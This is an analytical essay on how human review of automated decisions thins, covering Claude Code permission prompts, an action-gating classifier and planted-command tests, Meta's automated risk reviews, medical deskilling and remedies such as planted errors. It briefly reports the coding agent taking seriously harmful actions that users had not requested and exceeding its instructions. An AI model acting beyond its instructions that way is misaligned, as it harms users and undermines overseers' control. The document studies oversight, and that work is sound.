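Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default as "purposefully conservative", because the program asked the user before every file change and every command. Work stopped until the user answered, which made the user a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

A Claude Code user could leave the default in seconds by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that let some commands run without asking, or starting a session with all checks bypassed. Customers readily left the overdraft default that Willis studied because banks worked to get them out of it, but Claude Code's users had their own reason to leave, since each question held up their work.

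Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. These users had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

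Review had thinned further by the summer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Wrote their own rule letting some commands run unasked | 49.5% of active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Ever bypassed all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
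| Started with all checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users who had made their own rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, even though such a program can do almost anything a command can. A rule meant to save a few clicks could therefore end nearly all review of commands.

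In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the approval rate at 93%. Rejections therefore fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in less than five months. Users may have become less careful, but the program may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

### One planted command per tester

To test whether people notice dangerous commands before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

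The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran its classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action, on the same commands, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
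| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The lower rate is barely above the 3% of ordinary prompts that real users reject, so by then the testers may hardly have been reading. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the timing was random, those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

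Fatigue also explains less of the failure than it seems to, because testers let most of the commands through even at the start. They stopped 13.6% overall, and would have stopped about 17% if they had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning.

The test probably makes the classifier look too good compared with human reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own files. The commands were also obviously dangerous. In real work, the danger often depends on what the developer meant, which she can judge better than any classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified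 the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. However, users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when people let it work for longer.

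### The default changes in August 2026

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which the classifier decides instead of the user. People who had already set a different default kept it, and anyone could switch back with a keystroke. Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's API still had to turn auto mode on themselves for a while longer.

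That exception did not last long. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. timwei (2026) writes in a user tutorial, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, that an update on 25 September extended this default to all plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers in most of its other Claude apps.

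Utah's prescription pilots reduce review after physicians have checked a set number of cases, whereas Anthropic changed its default after comparing human review with a replacement. Under the new default, work continues unless the person interrupts it, instead of waiting for her approval. The program automatically goes back to asking her if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

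The change adds a check for users who used to bypass them all, unless they switch it off. For users who used to read every command carefully, it replaces their own judgement with the classifier's, which Anthropic acknowledged in March was "arguably a regression". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Erosion, or a better way to oversee?

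In its February study, Anthropic interprets the trend as a change of method, in which people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. Experienced users relied more on automatic approval, but they also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the program finishes, asks something or the user stops it.

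But someone who approves every step can refuse a command without interrupting anything. If she refuses 7% of prompts, as users did in March, and refusals are spread evenly, a turn with five prompts has a 30% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30

Even with two prompts, the chance is about 14%, above the 9% interruption rate. Experienced users may therefore intervene less often overall, although they interrupt more.

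Many interruptions have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to add technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

Users' responses to plans are better evidence for the optimistic view. When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but the figure shows that people who click through commands still pay attention to where the work is going. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks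 doubled, so some of the lost review was probably unnecessary.

Human review of individual commands has clearly eroded, since people check fewer of them and catch few of the dangerous ones. Protection against obviously dangerous commands has probably still improved, because the classifier catches far more of them than people did. It is less clear who will notice the classifier's mistakes, since the testers caught few of them.

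### Meta's product teams decide whether to ask

Meta itself decided to reduce human review. People used to check almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and had to approve it before launch. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that up to 90% of these reviews would soon be automated. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

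People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide which ones. This is review on request, but unlike a refused borrower, who might benefit from a review, a product team that asks for one mostly gets a delay, and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. The users who might be harmed can't ask for a review because they don't know the feature is coming.

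Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. They also suggested that users in the EU might be partly shielded, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions for the EU.

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the *New York Times*. By March 2026 the company was conducting tens of thousands of risk reviews a year with AI at the centre. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Meta's compliance chief, Protti, describes the goal as making manual processes "the fallback — not the default". In most cases, Protti writes, AI does a first pass and experts double-check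 for accuracy. This could mean experts see every review or only a sample, and Protti gives no figures for how many risks the experts or the AI miss.

If reviewers at Meta used to approve nearly everything without much thought, little oversight has been lost. An internal count of the problems that manual reviews found would help settle whether they did. One former employee doubted that speed was worth it, telling Allyn and Bond that outside scrutiny of new products regularly found issues Meta should have taken more seriously.

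### Does overseeing a machine weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The person who uses an agent also has to supervise it. She must follow a fast stream of commands, plans and explanations while doing her own work, and after many routine approvals she stops paying close attention.

Second, she loses the skills she needs to notice mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them sharp. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet she still has to handle the rare and difficult cases.

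Third, her careless approvals may make the next system harder to oversee. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers count her approval as a success, training will favour such output over output that invites scrutiny, even if no developer intends it.

The Claude Code test supports the first step, although most testers missed the command even early on. The third step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop that nobody has measured. Most of the argument over evidence concerns the second step, where the best data come from medicine.

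In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors couldn't choose when to use it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

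The doctors' workload rose over the same period, from 795 examinations to 1,382, after Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022 and let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

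With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. In a pooled analysis of 20 trials, such systems raised detection by about 8 points. If AI had only made the doctors careless on the days without it, their detection rate with it should have been higher than before. Something else, such as workload or a change in patients, may have lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials partly overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had worsened doctors' performance in the comparison group.

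The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the ones they missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

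| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group. The Norwegian study was larger than the Polish one, but its doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could therefore be right if doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover when it is gone. The Norwegian study might also have missed a small loss, because it didn't count the smallest polyps and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

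*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of lost skill after the use of medical AI. The claim that overseeing automated decisions weakens the reviewer is therefore much better supported for attention than for skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user something to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Users who approve commands with little scrutiny but reject two plans in five may already be adapting.

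### Minutes, months and years

| What fell | Change | Time | Did the default change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped by testers | About 17% to 5% | One session | No |
| Claude Code sessions without full automatic approval | About 80% to under 60% | 750 sessions, within five months | No |
| Command-line users with no self-made rule | About 1 point a week | Weeks to months | No |
| Polish examinations in which doctors found an adenoma without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | About three months | No |
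| Meta risk reviews done by people | Nearly all to a planned 10% or so | About a year | Yes |

These speeds aren't strictly comparable, because the table mixes attention, settings, skill and company policy. Kentucky's judges changed even more slowly. They returned to their old habits over several years, though they were moving away from the machine's recommendations.

How fast review declines is also a poor guide to how hard it is to restore. A tired tester would probably be more alert after a night's sleep, and the Norwegian results suggest that doctors recover too. But a rule that lets commands run without approval stays in place until the user deletes it, and Meta would have to hire and train replacements for the reviewers it dismissed, so the slower losses may matter more.

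### What can we blame on the default?

In four of the five rows, review thinned while the default stayed the same, so a change in the default can't have caused those declines, though the default itself may have contributed. Claude Code's old default produced the many prompts that users learned to click through. It also started everyone on manual approval, including people who would never have chosen it. Anthropic accepts that part of the trend in its February study may be these users gradually finding the settings they wanted. For them, the default slowed the loss of review until they found those settings.

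Accuracy also matters. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful check takes ten seconds, and it catches 80% of dangerous commands. Under the earlier rule that a check pays when p × d × L > c, the user should read each command only if missing a dangerous one would cost her more than

10 seconds / (0.001 × 0.8) = 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours of work. Losing a day's code would cost more than that, so clicking through isn't always sensible, even for someone who thinks only of her own time. But if the agent improves until one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure rises to 35 hours, and far fewer mistakes would be worth looking for.

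The effect of work pressure is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Within about a year, Meta changed its default, cut reviewers and rewarded fast launches. In Poland, the introduction of AI and the increase in patients came within weeks of each other.

An experiment that isolated the default would assign new Claude Code users at random to one of four versions.

| | Prompts only for risky actions | Prompts for every action |
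|---|---|---|
| Approval on, user may turn it off | A | B |
| Approval off, user may turn it on | C | D |

The classifier would protect all four groups from real harm, and people in any group could switch with one keystroke. After a month, Anthropic would show a few harmless fake commands, like those in its test, to everyone who still had approval on. Comparing group A with group C would measure the effect of the default, and comparing it with group B would measure the effect of volume.

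The comparison has to include people who have approval off, counting them as having stopped nothing. Suppose 90% of group A still have approval on and stop 20% of the dangerous commands they see, while only 10% of group C turn it on but stop 50%. Group A then stops 18% of all its dangerous commands and group C only 5%, even though group C's reviewers catch a larger share of what they review.

Anthropic could make a rougher comparison from its own records, because it changed the default for individual and Team users about six weeks before changing it for everyone else. If manual approval fell sharply on the first plans in those weeks and held steady on the Enterprise plan, a better model released to both groups couldn't explain the difference. But Anthropic also stopped charging the first group for the classifier a week before the switch, and it prompted some people in that group who had chosen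 manual approval to reconsider. Enterprise users also don't always choose their own mode, because company administrators can set it for them. The records would show how many people kept manual approval on, but without planted commands they wouldn't show how many still read what they approved.

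## Which rules keep human review from becoming a formality?

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which suggests that people pay more attention when each question matters more. Some proposals therefore give reviewers fewer items to review. Others change what reviewers see first, test whether they catch mistakes, or require an organisation to prove that its reviewers are effective before it relies on them.

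### Fewer and weightier review points

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an AI agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing a person all the changes together. A bank could similarly send its officers only the refusals where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Under UK government guidance quoted by Shoosmiths, a person must be present before generative AI takes destructive or irreversible actions, such as sending emails or modifying records. With that rule, an office that sends hundreds of emails a day would soon be back to approving one prompt after another.

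*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The workshops did not record how many errors each approach caught.

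Using fewer review points saves time, but no one reads the decisions that fall outside them. If officers received only borderline scores, they would miss errors in the other cases, as with the semi-autonomous lending systems described earlier. A reviewer may also approve a batch of 50 changes because 49 of them look fine.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

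| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing functions | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped on the questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on them than those who had no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy. The three versions of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants tended to trust and like the system less when they did better on the questions it got wrong, so it may be hard to persuade people to adopt such designs.

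Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge fictional defendants from witness statements. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their judgement, only 43% ended up with the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

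Judging first also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Only 35% of them judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 63% of people who saw the AI's assessment first. Similarly, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, says of the meal experiment that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

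Later evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the few methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three types of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

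A bank could make better use of the officer's first judgement by not asking her to revise it. She would record her decision, and if the software disagreed, the bank would send the file to a second officer. This would preserve the independent opinion that Agudo's participants tended to give up. It would also use up most of the time the software was meant to save, so it makes sense mainly for serious decisions or a random sample of cases.

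A less demanding change is to make correcting the machine as easy as accepting its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

### Planting errors, as airports do

When an airport screener spots a fictional threat projected onto an X-ray image, the system displays a message saying it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport.

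Planted errors can improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were another. Detection of the letter planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A bank that planted only false debts might therefore make its officers better at finding false debts but no better at noticing that two applicants had been mixed up.

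Planted errors also have to look real, because reviewers who can recognise the tests can score well without checking anything else. In a sample of projected images, airport screeners thought 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

The results also have to reach someone who uses them. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had not sent all their results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. The missing results limited what the security agency could learn, though the agency later fixed the problem.

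Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. The organisation must also make sure a planted error can't harm anyone if the reviewer misses it.

### When detection falls from 60 to 30

Suppose a team of loan officers reviews 10,000 refusals a month, and the bank plants 100 fictional applications that the software has refused by obvious mistake. The officers catch 60 of them in March and 30 in September.

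A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the team would catch in the long run.

| | Caught | Plausible detection rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| September | 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| Fall | 30 points | 17 to 43 points |

The last row comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.13

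If the team's true detection rate hadn't changed, a gap this large would appear less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. A fall from 60 to 52 could easily be due to chance, and so could a fall from six to three if the bank planted only ten errors a month. The intervals should be somewhat wider if a few officers account for most of the misses.

If the software also wrongly refuses 200 real applicants a month, and officers catch those mistakes at the same rate as the planted ones, the number they miss each month has risen from 80 to 140.

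A regulator could require the bank to act when the whole interval lies below 50%. With 100 planted errors, that means 40 catches or fewer. September's result would trigger the rule. A team whose true catch rate was 50% would trigger it by chance about one month in 35. A team at 45% would trigger it in fewer than one month in five, so the bank should also add up the results over several months to catch a slow decline.

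Once triggered, the rule could require the bank to:

- hold new refusals until a second officer has read them;
- re-read a random sample of September's refusals, and all of them if the sample contains too many mistakes;
- find out whether the officers missed one kind of error or all kinds, and cut the caseload if they were short of time;
- pass a new test with 100 different errors before returning to normal.

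Re-reading all 10,000 refusals at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, so the bank has a strong reason to stay above the threshold. If the bank repeatedly failed the new test, the regulator could treat its refusals as solely automated, much as the EDPS proposes when staff rely heavily on recommendations.

The rule should apply to the team, not to each officer. In a team of ten, each officer sees about ten planted errors a month. An officer who normally catches 60% will catch three or fewer in about one month in 18. If all ten are equally good, there is a 43% chance each month that at least one will do this badly. A bank that retrained or dismissed officers on this basis would often pick the wrong ones.

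Planting errors may also give officers more reason to read the files. In the earlier break-even calculation, a careful check was no longer worthwhile for an officer when fewer than 2.5% of files contained an error. The 100 planted errors raise that share from 2% to about 3%, so careful checking becomes worthwhile again if missing a planted error is as bad for an officer as missing a real one.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

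Planted errors test the reviewers, but they can't measure how many mistakes the software makes in cases that never reach a reviewer. To estimate that, an organisation can have someone re-decide a random sample of those cases, much as the US health inspector general did with insurance denials.

Suppose a bank audits 400 refusals that nobody contested and finds 8 mistakes, or 2%. Out of 10,000 such refusals, probably between 100 and 390 are wrong. At 12 minutes per case, the audit takes 80 hours. If it includes cases that reviewers have approved, it also gives them a reason to be careful, because somebody may discover an error they missed.

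An audit fails if the auditors make the same mistakes as the software. A second officer who reads the same false credit record will approve the same refusal, so at least some audits should contact the applicant or check the original documents. Correcting the refusals of the 8 people in the sample doesn't help others who were wrongly refused unless the bank also finds and reopens similar cases.

### Workload limits and minimum times

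A workload limit caps the number of files at what reviewers can read properly. The rule must also specify whether extra files wait or go out unreviewed, because otherwise a manager will probably cut the time per file to fit them in.

Some evidence supports protecting reviewers' time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical professionals making pathology assessments with AI advice seemed to give the advice more weight under time pressure. Protecting that time means the organisation has to pay for more reviewers or accept a backlog.

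Minimum review times are easier to enforce but less convincing. A program that disables the "approve" button for two minutes can't make the officer read the file. Becker and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to make people wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. A minimum also wastes time on easy files. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether review time rises when cases are more complex. An officer who spends 40 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or fifty, probably isn't reading the long ones.

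They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. These are sensible precautions against tiredness, but there is little evidence on how many more errors they would help reviewers catch.

### Publishing the rates

An organisation that already records request, overturn and override rates can publish them with little extra work, and doing so can be useful. Without the Medicare Advantage figures, for example, nobody would know that patients and doctors appeal only one denial in nine.

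Each rate is also easy to improve in the wrong way. A platform can lower its request rate by hiding the complaint form, and an insurer can lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals. Override rates are especially risky targets. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Such guidance encourages staff to override more, although in many studies human overrides made decisions worse.

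Organisations should therefore publish these rates alongside the error rate from a random audit. A request rate of 1% would be reassuring if the audit found that 0.1% of decisions were wrong, but alarming if it found that 10% were. Regulators would also have to define the terms, or the figures will be hard to compare, like those platforms report under the Digital Services Act.

### Exemptions that expire

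A regulator could exempt an organisation from human review for a year, after which review resumes automatically unless the organisation produces new evidence. This would be a penalty default in Ayres and Gertner's sense. The exemption should also end when the software changes substantially, since the old evidence may not apply to the new version.

Expiry dates are hard to enforce if the organisation has dismissed its reviewers after a year without reviews, because the regulator would then have to choose between renewing on poor evidence and stopping the service. Requiring the organisation to keep a few trained reviewers, who could do the audits, would help. Renewal can also become a formality, particularly if the organisation chooses which evidence to submit. No one appears to have tested whether expiry dates keep human review effective.

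### Green's argument for proof before adoption

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

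Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before they adopt them for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to work through several steps:

1. Check whether the use should be banned outright, as Green believes police facial recognition should be.
2. Assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm can mostly decide if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If neither is true, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people keep the decision, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them.
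3. Test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it.
4. Plan how to monitor the reviewers after adoption.
5. Publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This moves the burden of proof. Suppose a council wants software to choose families for investigation and promises that a social worker will review each case. Under most of the policies Green studied, that promise is enough, and a family who thinks the review is worthless has to show why. Green would presume that oversight is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise". Under that presumption, the council couldn't use the software if nobody knew whether social workers could spot its mistakes.

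Agencies don't always test how well human reviewers and automated systems work together unless told to. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration had rated certain airport body scanners without counting operators' ability to resolve the alarms. If a scanner flags 90% of hidden objects and operators then find 70% of those, only 63% of hidden objects are found.

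#### The replies

Delaying an algorithm to test it is harmful when the present system is worse. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges predicted less accurately than the algorithm, so a year of testing could mean another year of avoidable mistakes. Green replies that an agency can still reform its decisions in other ways without adopting an algorithm. His test also compares the new arrangement with existing decisions, so a modest improvement would be enough to pass.

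Testing is expensive too. To reliably distinguish reviewers who catch 60% of errors from those who catch 50%, an agency needs nearly 400 test errors in each group. A small council couldn't afford that for every program. Several councils could share a test, or the seller could pay for it, but the results would then come from other staff with a different workload.

It is also hard to know how well tests predict daily work. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly in one experiment, but only 46% when a simulated AI gave them the wrong answer. After a reassuring start, the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs.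 Green's first round of tests used members of the public, so it might make oversight look worse than it is.

Tests can also make human review look better than it is. Participants know that someone is watching, and a short test can miss slow changes like the one in Kentucky, where judges changed their behaviour over years. This is a reason to follow the first test with more measurement after adoption, as Green proposes. A council could start with a small live trial that includes planted errors, and expand it only while its staff keep catching them.

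### Which default for which decision?

These remedies cost too much to apply everywhere, so lawmakers have to choose which decisions a person should review without being asked. One reasonable approach is to require review of hard-to-reverse decisions before they take effect. If the affected person can't notice an error, review shouldn't depend on her asking for it. If the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks, testing the machine may protect people better than having someone approve its answers. The choice should also account for volume, because people can read only so many cases properly.

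| Decision | Suggested default | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing a defendant or ending someone's benefits | Mandatory review beforehand | The harm is hard to undo, and a conversation can reveal facts the software lacks |
| Refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant | Review of refusals by default, with planted errors | Applicants often can't tell that the software made a mistake |
| Removing an ordinary post | Review on request, with random audits | Users notice, can explain the context and can get the post back |
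| Cutting off a live broadcast of an attack | Software acts first, and a person reviews it soon afterwards | Waiting does more harm than a brief mistake |
| Checking a photograph for diabetic eye disease | Tests before release, then expert audits of normal results | Clinic staff can't improve on the answer, and patients can't notice a miss |

This scheme faces serious objections. The four considerations can conflict, as they do for an agent that sends thousands of irreversible emails. Organisations would also have a reason to describe their decisions as reversible. A bank could call a loan refusal reversible because it can approve the loan a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. A single right to human review for every significant decision would be easier to understand and harder to evade.

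The scheme also concentrates on decisions that hurt the person concerned. An officer who reads only refusals will never see a loan that software wrongly approved for someone who can't repay it. Nobody has compared these defaults with each other in practice, so the table is based on separate studies of judges, doctors, insurers and online volunteers.

Besides catching errors, review can give people a chance to explain themselves to a human. Someone about to lose her benefits may want that chance even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. Under this scheme she would get it without asking because her loss is hard to reverse, but a user whose post was removed would have to request it.
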